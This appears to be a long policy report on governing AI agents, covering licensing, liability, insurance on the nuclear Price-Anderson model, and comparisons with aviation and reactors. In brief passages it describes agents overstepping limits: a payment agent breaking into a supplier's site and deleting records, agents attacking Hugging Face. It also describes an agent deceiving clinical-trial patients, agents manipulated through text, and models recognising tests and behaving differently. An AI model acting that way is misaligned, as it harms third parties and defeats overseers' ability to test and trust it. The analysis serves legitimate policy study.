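The June interventions delayed models by 12 and 19 days. Even short delays matter because, as Amodei observes, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer released a new flagship every four months and each needed a 30-day review, its newest finished model would be off the market a quarter of the time. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy Stratfor, warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

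Critics have good reason to expect worse, given experience in aviation and nuclear power. Certifying a new type of aircraft takes years, and the United States is now rewriting its reactor rules partly to speed up licensing. Licensing reforms can also come too late to help much. Third Way's figures show that nearly all operating American reactors went through the older two-step licensing process.

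A strict deadline protects developers from delays but can make the review meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a federal blueprint that would require models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department. Under the blueprint, the office could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation was late. The review would therefore depend on the office having enough staff to finish on time.

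Delay can even reduce safety, because if every update needs approval, repairs for dangerous faults have to wait too. A sensible law would let developers release urgent repairs immediately and justify them afterwards, and would require full reviews only for changes that affect what an agent can do or how often it breaks its limits. The authority would also need money for enough testers to keep up. The reply to critics depends on that funding, but Congress can grant the power to license without providing the money.

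### What would a model have to prove?

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares frontier AI with medicines, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves after trials that manufacturers run to an agreed standard. The comparison fails in several respects. A drug is a fixed product, while an agent combines a model, scaffolding and tools that different companies supply and change. Drug trials measure known kinds of harm, but nobody can list all the harms an agent might cause, let alone estimate their odds. A fault in one system may also spread to others, as when agents leave instructions for one another.

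Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work, and think that governments could learn from lighter rules first while test methods improve. This is persuasive for a licence that covers everything a general-purpose model might do, but less so for a narrow licence, which can set a more testable standard than "safe for the world". For example, a narrow licence could require that an agent exceed its approval limit no more than once in 10,000 payments. About 30,000 independent runs without a breach would support that claim.

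The current proposals mostly leave open how much risk is acceptable. Under the FRONTIER Act, a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. An auditor would have to estimate those benefits before anyone had used the model, and a very useful model could be allowed more risk than a mediocre one. Cantwell's proposal leaves the standards to NIST. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes binding federal standards that the government would develop with industry and revise regularly, with government examiners to check compliance. This is a more realistic way to get a usable standard, though the companies that help write it will have an interest in keeping it lenient.

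### Open-weight and foreign models

Withdrawing a licence is effective only if someone can also withdraw the model. No one can do this for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once the weights are published, and that controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but it would not remove copies from the computers of unconnected users, so a licensing decision for such a model would have to be made before release to be effective.

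American courts may limit that decision. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment is also unclear, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. American courts are traditionally most suspicious of rules that require permission to publish, and they expect such rules to have narrow criteria, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, which would be worth having for closed models as well.

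An American licensing requirement also cannot stop foreign developers, such as Chinese companies, from training models. If they make the weights public, American businesses can run the models without asking permission. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that training would also become too cheap for licensing to contain the technology.

A licence can be useful even if it does not stop a technology from spreading. A rule that banks may connect only approved agents to their payment systems would apply to Chinese, open-weight and home-made agents alike, because banks are easy to find and already have a regulator. It would not stop a criminal from running an agent in secret. Licensing the most capable models, which have tended to be closed and American, could still delay them and give others time to prepare defences before similar models become freely available.

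### Political discretion

Officials who can refuse a licence can also use that power to reward friends and punish enemies. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who gives one political party early access to a model before an election and refuses the other. By the time of the June withdrawal, Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Defense Department since February, and the administration had fought in court to label the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who suspected that the withdrawal had more to do with this dispute than with the model, and who called the result the worst version of a licensing regime.

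No public evidence establishes the government's motive. It may have had good security reasons, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done the same. But officials explained so little that outsiders could not have told an honest decision from a vindictive one.

The government used this power in 2026 without any licensing law and while promising not to create one, so leaving the law as it is would leave this discretion in place. These events suggest a different lesson from the one opponents of regulation tend to draw, which is that nobody should have such a power. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the June order as part of a broader habit of governing through executive discretion instead of ordinary rule-making. Axios' *AI+ Government* similarly reported that case-by-case interventions had produced a "shadow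 AI policy" without clear rules.

A statute could limit it by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a hearing. The FRONTIER Act goes further and would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. But officials could still cite a different reason, such as ordinary trade or intelligence concerns, and the president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce at will. An independent commission with fixed terms would offer more protection in principle, though recent presidents have claimed wide powers to dismiss commissioners.

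A voluntary system avoids some of these dangers, but it cannot bind a developer that does not want to take part, as Just Security argued about the June order. Developers that refuse a review may be the ones that most need it.

### What experts and the public support

Surveys find strong support for checks before release, but few ask directly about a licence. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, of whom 51 replied. Of these, 98% agreed at least somewhat that leading developers should assess a model's risks before deployment, test it for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit it. The researchers chose whom to invite, and many of the experts already worked on AI safety. The statements were about what companies should do, and an expert can support outside audits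 without wanting a government agency to approve releases.

In *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked larger groups a broader question, which was whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Among 5,410 American adults, 58% chose "not far enough", as did 56% of 1,013 AI experts, even though the experts were far more optimistic about AI in general.

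In 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed about 3,600 people on AI policies, including one closer to a licence. Before answering, respondents received a short briefing and arguments for and against each policy. Roughly eight in ten, including large majorities of both parties, favoured requiring AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use. This is better evidence than a quick poll because respondents had at least seen the objections, but the question was more about uses such as hiring and medical decisions than about frontier models.

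People also seem willing to accept some delay. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a survey of 3,128 adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of 2,000 adults found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proved safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Few people would object to the word "safe", and the institute campaigns for such limits, so the result probably overstates how many would support a particular bill.

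All these surveys predate the incidents and withdrawals of 2026, and none asked respondents who should have the power to refuse a release. A person who wants a government test before release might still object to a secret test, or to a president they distrust making the final decision.

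## Liability and insurance: economic theory and the nuclear precedent

An AI agent can pass a government review and still cause damage. Courts usually decide who pays for it by applying liability rules that are much older than AI. Those rules also give developers a reason to spend money on safety, but the incentive weakens when the possible harm far exceeds what the developer could pay. Congress faced this problem with nuclear reactors in 1957, and its solution has become a model for AI proposals.

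### One accident under three rules

Suppose the manufacturer's payment agent can't download an invoice from a supplier's website. The agent finds a security flaw, breaks in, and deletes the supplier's order records while looking for the invoice. The supplier loses €400,000. It could sue the model's developer, the vendor that built the payment product, or the manufacturer that was using it.

In a *negligence* claim, the supplier must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The claim may fail because many courts don't compensate purely financial losses when the claimant had no contract with the defendant. The lawyers might therefore argue about whether deleted records count as damaged property.

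A company can be negligent even if its competitors take no more care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) discusses a 1932 American case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs then carried radios that could receive weather warnings, but the court held that a reasonable owner would have fitted them. By the same reasoning, a developer that failed to monitor its agents could be negligent even if no other developer monitored theirs.

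American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by its size, L. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L.

If a €10,000 filter would have eliminated a 5% chance of a €400,000 loss, the vendor should have installed it, because the expected loss was €20,000.

*Product liability* concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the loss. For design defects, American courts often also require proof that a reasonable, safer design was available. They have disagreed about whether software is a product.

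Under *strict liability*, the supplier needs to prove only that the agent caused the loss. American law applies this rule to keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* that it should apply to frontier AI too. A related rule makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit at work, however well the employer supervised them. If courts treated agents like employees, the manufacturer would pay for wrongs the agents commit in their work.

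| Defendant | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It should have known that the model might break into systems | The model was defective | The model caused the loss |
| Vendor | It gave the agent open internet access without a filter | The payment product was defective | The payment product caused the loss |
| Manufacturer | It ignored warnings or gave the agent too much access | Usually no claim, because it did not make or sell the product | The agent caused the loss while working for it |

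Companies can divide such losses among themselves by contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the client. A term like that binds the client but not outsiders who never agreed to it, such as the supplier.

### Liability as an incentive

A company that must pay for the harm it causes will buy a precaution whenever the precaution costs less than it is likely to save in damages. In theory, the company stops at the efficient level of care, where one more euro of safety spending would prevent exactly one euro of expected harm.

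Negligence and strict liability can both lead to this level of care, but they have different effects on how much a company uses a risky technology. Under negligence, a careful vendor pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so liability gives it no reason to limit the number of agents, even if doubling them doubles the accidents. Under strict liability, it pays for all of them, so it also has to consider whether each additional agent is worth the risk.

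These results assume that companies understand the risks, courts make no mistakes and defendants can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several reasons why frontier developers might take too little care even when liability rules are clear. They are racing for market share, competitors can copy their safety research, and founders tend to be optimistic. A company might also expect the government to rescue it after a disaster.

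### When the harm exceeds what the firm can pay

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $20 million a year, even under strict liability with perfect courts.

| Precaution | Yearly benefit to everyone | Yearly benefit to the developer |
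|---|---|---|
| Removes the risk | $200 million | $20 million |
| Halves the chance of an accident | $100 million | $10 million |
| Halves the damage, to $100 billion | $100 million | Nothing |

Removing the risk for $50 million a year would leave the public far better off but the developer $30 million worse off. The developer would therefore skip any such precaution costing between $20 million and $200 million. The last row is especially worrying for agents because a developer that would go bankrupt either way gains nothing from a system that shuts them down quickly, even though that system might greatly limit the damage.

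Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*, because a court can't make it pay in full. The largest AI developers are worth far more than $20 billion, so the gap is smaller for them. But much of their value depends on expected profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out just as the claims arrived.

Compulsory insurance can restore some of the incentive. If the developer had to insure the full $200 billion, a fair premium would be about $200 million a year. An insurer that could verify the $50 million precaution might cut the premium by nearly $200 million, which would give the developer good reason to take the precaution.

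Insurance can also make companies less careful because someone else pays for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to reduce it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting the customer's work, and charging more for bad practices. Their success varies by industry, and Trout cites insurers that underpriced policies to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. He works for an AI insurer, though it did not fund the research.

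### The Price-Anderson Act

Private insurers in the 1950s could not cover the worst possible reactor accident, and companies hesitated to build reactors without insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was meant to guarantee money for victims and to remove the threat of ruinous claims. At first it limited total liability for an accident to $560 million, of which insurers provided $60 million and the federal government $500 million.

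In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a pool funded by reactor owners. The pool grew as more reactors opened. By November 1982 the government no longer had to back large commercial reactors in normal circumstances, as the NRC told Congress in 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current arrangement.

| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
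|---|---|---|
| Private insurance, which every site must carry | Insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool, collected after the accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, at up to $158 million per reactor | About $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge, if necessary | The same owners | About $750 million |
| **Total** | | **About $16.3 billion** |

If the damage exceeds the total, Congress must decide whether to provide more. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor into the pool each year, so collecting the full amount could take nearly seven years.

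The Act also simplifies claims by *channelling* them to the reactor's owner. The owner's insurance covers other companies that might be liable, such as the supplier of a faulty valve, so victims don't have to work out which company caused the accident. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), an industry body, adds that a single federal court handles the claims. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defences, which makes its liability close to strict. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because this system covers them.

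Insurance for $500 million of damage is fairly cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2% of the cover. A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all of these policies.

The accident at Three Mile Island showed that insurers could pay quickly under this system. By the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, insurers had money available for them. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. But the last lawsuit ended only in 2003, 24 years after the accident. Insurers paid about $71 million in total, including $29 million for expenses. No American accident has yet needed the industry pool, so nobody knows how well it would work.

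The pool does little to punish the owner that has an accident. After a $10 billion accident, that owner would pay the same share per reactor as every other owner. It would also lose its plant, which is a strong incentive to be careful. An AI developer might not suffer a comparable loss, because it could retrain a faulty model and sell it again within weeks.

### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics say the cap lets reactor owners avoid paying for the worst accidents. The NRC's estimates of damage outside the plant in an extreme accident ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). The top estimate is more than three times the current cap. The NRC put the damage from Fukushima at more than $200 billion. However, that accident involved three reactors, and an American equivalent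 would have a higher limit of about $48 billion.

The nuclear industry has replied that its customers, not taxpayers, pay for its insurance. The economist Anthony Heyes argued in the magazine Regulation (2002) that this does not rule out a subsidy, because owners do not have to insure against damage above the cap. If the government promised to pay a driver's largest claims, the driver would be subsidized even in years without a crash. This argument is persuasive, and the main disagreement is over how much the subsidy is worth.

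One academic estimate was as high as $33 million per reactor a year. Heyes and a co-author corrected an error in it and got a figure about ten times lower, but Heyes later admitted that both estimates were unreliable. Both calculations used insurance premiums to infer the risk of a catastrophe, which assumes that insurers knew the true risk.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, from 2008, used engineering studies instead and estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year. It added that even a figure ten times higher would raise the cost of nuclear electricity by only about 1%. But its estimate is only as reliable as the calculated accident frequencies behind it. The cap is a subsidy, but these studies can't show whether it is large.

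The Price-Anderson Act caps liability, but it also helps victims, who might otherwise have had to prove negligence against several companies, none of which could pay $16 billion. The cap weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents, so the public depends more on the NRC's inspectors to prevent them.

### A nuclear-style scheme for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for frontier AI developers. The rules would apply only to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Only the developer would be strictly liable, and the law would cap its total liability. Developers would have to be insured up to that cap.

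Trout argues that a proposal to make developers more careful can include a liability cap, because bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays. If the cap were well above the developer's wealth and the developer had to insure the whole amount, its expected payment would rise. The cap would also keep premiums affordable, and Trout doubts that raising it far above about $200 billion would lead to much more care.

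He makes developers responsible because they can often prevent harm at the lowest cost, especially when agents work with little human direction. That reasoning fits a case where an agent breaks into a website without being asked. It fits less well if the manufacturer using the agent ignored warnings and gave the agent an administrator's password. If the developer were exclusively liable, the manufacturer would pay nothing even though it could easily have prevented the harm.

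Trout expects insurers to improve safety as well as pay claims. They would probably have to pool their money to cover large losses, so they would have less reason to compete by relaxing their standards. In his 2025 article, he recommends a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, but would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement with an insurer it alone owns.

Such a pool would be harder to build for AI. Reactor owners raise $15 billion by paying up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors. If there were only five frontier developers, each would have to pay $3 billion to raise the same amount, or $40 billion to raise $200 billion. One accident could also damage the income of all five just as they had to pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that insurers and developers might disagree about which events count as an insurable AI incident. A radiation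 release is much easier to identify than a loss that an agent contributed to.

### Weil's case for punitive damages

Some catastrophes would be too large for any insurance to cover. Weil proposes making developers pay for part of that risk earlier, when a smaller accident shows that they took it. Courts would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss, when a case suggests a danger of something much worse.

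His example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* is an agent that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces patients into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. If training and using the system also created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer should pay a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy, divided among the cases. Weil calculates one victim's share, S, as

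S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A).

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for. C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is the expected loss of all victims who could realistically be compensated. E_P measures how closely the victim's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and lower if they reduce that risk by less. E_A is the average of E_P across all victims.

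Suppose the payment agent also created a one-in-a-million chance of a €50 trillion catastrophe, so N is €50 million. The supplier's €400,000 is a tenth of the €4 million in expected losses to all victims, so its basic share of N is €5 million. If its injury is twice as closely linked to the catastrophic risk as the average injury, the award rises to €10 million. The link would be strong if the agent broke into computers and hid its actions, and weak if it made an arithmetic mistake.

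N is hard to estimate. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and another at one in 100 million, the awards based on their estimates will differ by a factor of 100. Weil suggests using evaluations of models' abilities and tendencies, but by the rule of three, ordinary testing would need about three million runs without a catastrophe to rule out even the one-in-a-million estimate. He would ask juries to choose an estimate from the range that a reasonable person could have reached at the time.

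American law is another obstacle, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and the supplier's €10 million is 25 times its loss.

Weil also concedes, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. He therefore gives heavy weight to how closely the risks of small accidents and catastrophes are linked. But courts would have to measure that link too, and nobody has yet shown that they can do so reliably.

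### The law in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and that it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. Only about a third of member states had published draft laws by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

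Claimants do not have to prove carelessness. In complex cases, a court can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, unless the defendant proves otherwise. A company can also weaken its case by refusing to hand over evidence. These rules matter for people harmed by AI agents because they rarely have access to the model or its logs.

However, the supplier in the example would gain nothing from the directive, which protects only people and does not cover data used for professional purposes. A photographer whose files were lost because of a faulty agent might have a claim for family pictures, but not for business records. ActuIA notes that a firm selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for lost money, which is the harm a payment agent is most likely to cause.

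A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove negligence, including for some losses the product rules don't cover. The European Commission announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The agent incidents of 2026 revived the debate, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that it now extends to harm done during testing, before a product reaches the market. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties in the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring the proposal back.

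### The law in the United States

The United States relies mainly on state negligence and product liability law. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. The supplier would still have to prove the rest of its case. SB 53, the state's reporting law, provides for fines but not compensation for victims.

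Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would have changed AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would have classed AI systems as products and let victims sue developers under federal law. The RISE Act would have protected developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors used their systems, if the developers published enough technical information.

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would keep developers accountable for severe harms, without a "blanket" exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that it does not define severe harm, specify who could sue or set a standard of care. The proposal also leaves open whether following federal safety rules would protect a developer from a claim or only count as evidence that the developer had been careful. If compliance gave full protection, developers would have little financial reason to fix dangers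 the rules did not cover.

The best-known court decisions concern chatbots. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong advice from its chatbot, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a boy's suicide proceed against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. Both cases suggest that courts will look for a company to hold responsible for what its software does, although neither concerned an agent that damaged someone else's computers.

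### What insurers will cover

Many older business policies did not mention AI, so insurers could face claims they had never priced. Some have responded by excluding such claims. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims, though AIG said it had no plans to do so yet. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

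The main worry is common-cause failure. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not 10,000 losses from one AI provider's mistake. Insurers can spread fire risk because a fire in Paris does not start one in Madrid, but they can't spread the risk of a shared fault in the same way.

Other insurers see a new market. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began selling similar cover through the Lloyd's market in 2025. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with AIUC-1, a standard for agents that includes security and reliability. Combining the two could give a vendor a reason to fix faults before it sells an agent, if the insurer tests the agent properly and doesn't relax the standard to win customers.

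Insurance cover for AI is still small compared with the harms that worry researchers. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. The higher figure is still less than the $500 million of cover that every American nuclear site must carry.

Insurers rarely publish their prices for such cover, and they have little history to base them on. A fair premium for a $1 billion loss is $1 million if the yearly chance of the loss is one in 1,000, but $100,000 if it is one in 10,000. Insurers can't tell which estimate is right from a few years without a loss, so they tend to charge extra for the uncertainty. Nuclear insurers also had few accidents to learn from, and relied on engineering models and inspections. AI insurers could do the same, but a developer may change an AI model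 before an inspector has finished examining it.

### Too late, too costly or too hard to prove?

OpenAI has proposed a system in which developers would remain liable but the government could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that a court can't undo a catastrophe and that there may be nobody left to sue. Supporters answer that the threat of paying damages deters harm before it happens. That argument is good for a €400,000 loss, but much weaker for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer anyway.

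In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) himself accepts that punitive damages won't work against a danger that gives no warning through smaller accidents. He adds that liability does little to fund safety research that competitors can copy and has little influence on governments that use AI. A developer could also move to a country with weaker rules and keep its assets there.

Legal scholars disagree about how large a role liability should play. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think it should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers profit from risks that other people bear. His argument works best for harms that developers can afford to pay for. For larger harms, it depends on compulsory insurance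 or punitive damages that courts may not allow.

Small companies worry that a single claim or a high premium could put them out of business. Exempting them would be a poor solution, because a company with few assets has the least to lose from a lawsuit. Weil would instead make insurance requirements increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). A small firm with a modest scheduling agent would then need little cover, much less than an equally small firm with a powerful hacking agent.

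Proving the cause can be difficult under any of the rules, even strict liability, because the supplier must still connect the loss to the agent. The supplier may not know whose agent broke in, just as Hugging Face did not at first know that OpenAI's agents had attacked it. Even if the supplier identifies the agent, the developer, vendor and manufacturer can blame one another. Channelling claims to one company would settle whom to sue, and a presumption like the European one would help when a defendant withholds its logs, but neither helps if nobody can trace the attack to an agent.

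## Comparative studies: how far AI agents resemble aircraft and reactors

Most safeguards proposed for AI agents come from older industries, so their value depends partly on whether agents fail in similar ways. Researchers disagree about which industry is the best guide and how much the differences between AI agents and older technologies matter.

### Forty-three comparisons with nuclear technology

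The broadest survey is by Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or institutions. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then followed up their references. The works fall into four groups:

- the early development of nuclear technology and the first attempts to control it;
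- international security and strategy, including deterrence;
- international institutions and treaties;
- domestic safety regulation.

The works on international institutions are often sceptical. Many discuss an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, but most stress that software would be much harder for inspectors to monitor than uranium. The works on domestic regulation are fewer and more recent. Hatz cites seven, including Ortega's proposal for incident reporting and Trout's for liability, and calls this group "quite optimistic" that AI rules can build on proven frameworks. Recommendations from this group include setting limits on acceptable risk in advance and letting private auditors work under public supervision.

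This optimism is weak evidence that the rules would work. Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI. A researcher who concluded early on that AI developers could learn nothing from reactors would probably not have written a qualifying paper. The seven works, as Hatz describes them, also propose rules without measuring what happens when an AI developer follows them.

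Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because we learn something by finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to keep studying nuclear history, but it does little to support any particular rule. Nuclear technology also arrived only once, and nobody can test how its history would have gone with different institutions.

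### Do similar dangers need similar rules?

Ortega argues more directly for borrowing from aviation and nuclear safety. He classes civil nuclear power, aviation, dangerous biological research and frontier AI as "security-critical" sectors, meaning that they pose extreme risks to national security. He argues that the worst events in each could kill at least thousands of people within months. His evidence includes a 1975 estimate of 3,000 early deaths from the worst reactor accident and the roughly 3,000 deaths in the attacks of 11 September 2001. For AI, he cites engineered pandemics, cyberattacks on power grids and loss of control, though he wrote in 2025 that public systems did not yet appear to pose much danger.

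The argument's weak step is inferring that similar harms call for similar rules. Earthquakes and pandemics can both kill thousands of people, but building codes that reduce earthquake deaths do not stop a virus from spreading. The aviation example has the same problem, because hijackers caused the deaths in 2001, and neither aircraft certification nor pilots' reports to NASA were designed to prevent hijackings.

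A better reason to borrow a safeguard is that both technologies fail in the same way. The 2026 incidents provide some evidence that they do. OpenAI's June warning did not reach the people who needed it, and neither did warnings before the TWA Flight 514 crash and the Three Mile Island accident. This similarity supports Ortega's proposal for incident reporting better than his comparison of death tolls does.

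His proposal would let a single agency investigate an incident and then order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. American aviation splits these roles between the NTSB, which investigates, and the FAA, which gives the orders. One agency might act faster, but it would sometimes have to investigate whether its own earlier orders had contributed to an accident.

### Lessons from finance, medicines and aviation

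Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) covers a wider range of industries. Ansari argues that nuclear arms control is a reasonable model for overseeing the hardware used to train AI, because a few large facilities do most of the training. Models in use, however, handle huge numbers of small requests through many companies, and Ansari considers three other industries closer to this situation.

| Industry | What it does | What AI regulators could borrow |
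|---|---|---|
| Finance | Banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments | Cloud companies and agent platforms could identify customers and watch for dangerous activity |
| Medicines | Regulators collect reports of side effects after approving a drug | Judge an agent by how people actually use it, and look for rare but severe harms |
| Aviation | Independent bodies investigate accidents without assigning blame | Separate incident reports from liability, and investigators from regulators |

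Ansari concludes that none of the three matches AI exactly. The comparison with finance is particularly useful for payment agents, but it requires a company between the user and the system. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company monitors it the way a bank monitors transactions.

There is some evidence that existing regulators can handle AI well in their own sectors. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 55 enforceable provisions in official guidance short of legislation, 15 of them in four documents for the financial sector. Financial regulators already had powers over the firms, a working system for reporting serious incidents, and laws that recognised the harm. Their limits also carry over to AI. A banking supervisor can tell a bank how to control its payment agent, but normally has no power over an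 AI developer's internal tests.

Governments can also learn from other industries how to prepare for failures. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha draws on nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure, where organisations agree in advance whom to notify and what terms to use. Mengesha proposes a registry where AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would file plans for specified emergencies. Such plans could have helped when Hugging Face was under attack and did not know whose agents were responsible. However, AI harms are less clearly bounded than reactor accidents or disease outbreaks, so the plans may not fit the emergency that occurs.

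Aviation also has stricter expectations about documents. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) compared aviation certification with AI governance and found no regulator that requires the documents governing an AI system to meet a standard of structural completeness before deployment. Such a standard could reveal that a developer had left out a hazard, but not that the developer had misjudged a hazard it included, as Boeing did with MCAS.

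### Nine properties compared

Whether a safeguard can move from aircraft and reactors to agents depends on which properties of the older technologies it relies on.

| Property | Aircraft and reactors | AI agents | Safeguards it weakens | Safeguards it leaves largely intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable design | Major changes need approval | Developers often change the model, scaffolding or tools | Stress tests, licences | Reporting, liability |
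| Known physics | Engineers can calculate many failures | No accepted theory predicts a model's behaviour | Stress tests, licences | Reporting, strict liability |
| Defined use | Carrying passengers or producing power | Almost any task on a computer | Stress tests, broad licences | Reporting, liability, licences for one use |
| Countable exposure | Public records of flights and reactor-years | Companies hold the records and count tasks differently | Reporting as a measure of risk; insurance for liability | Stress tests, licences |
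| Identifiable operator | A named airline or plant owner | Developer, vendor and customer share control, and outsiders may not know whose agent it is | Reporting, liability | Stress tests, licences for developers |
| Ease of copying | Each copy takes a factory or building site | Anyone with the weights can copy them quickly | Licences, liability | Stress tests, reporting |
| Speed of change | A new design takes years | A new generation can arrive within months | Licences, insurance for liability | Automated stress tests, reporting |
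| Hostile users | Guards and barriers keep most attackers away | Anyone who can send the agent text can try to manipulate it | Stress tests as an estimate of failure rates | Confidential reporting, liability, licences that cap damage |
| A system that may react to being tested | A wing cannot recognise a test | A model may recognise a test and behave differently | Stress tests, licences that rely on them | Reporting, liability |

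Incident reporting transfers best to AI agents because it does not require anyone to predict what an agent will do. Stress tests and licences face problems in more rows of the table because they depend on evidence gathered in advance. But some rows matter more than others. If nobody can identify an agent's operator, a victim has nobody to sue, however well the rest of the liability system works.

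Easy copying also has an advantage. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can repair every copy at once, while airlines had to modify the 737 MAX one aircraft at a time.

Products have behaved differently in tests before. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in millions of its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions on the road. Monitoring AI agents during real work could similarly catch behaviour that tests miss. The comparison is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software deliberately, so investigators could look for it in the code. A model may learn to recognise tests without any engineer intending it.

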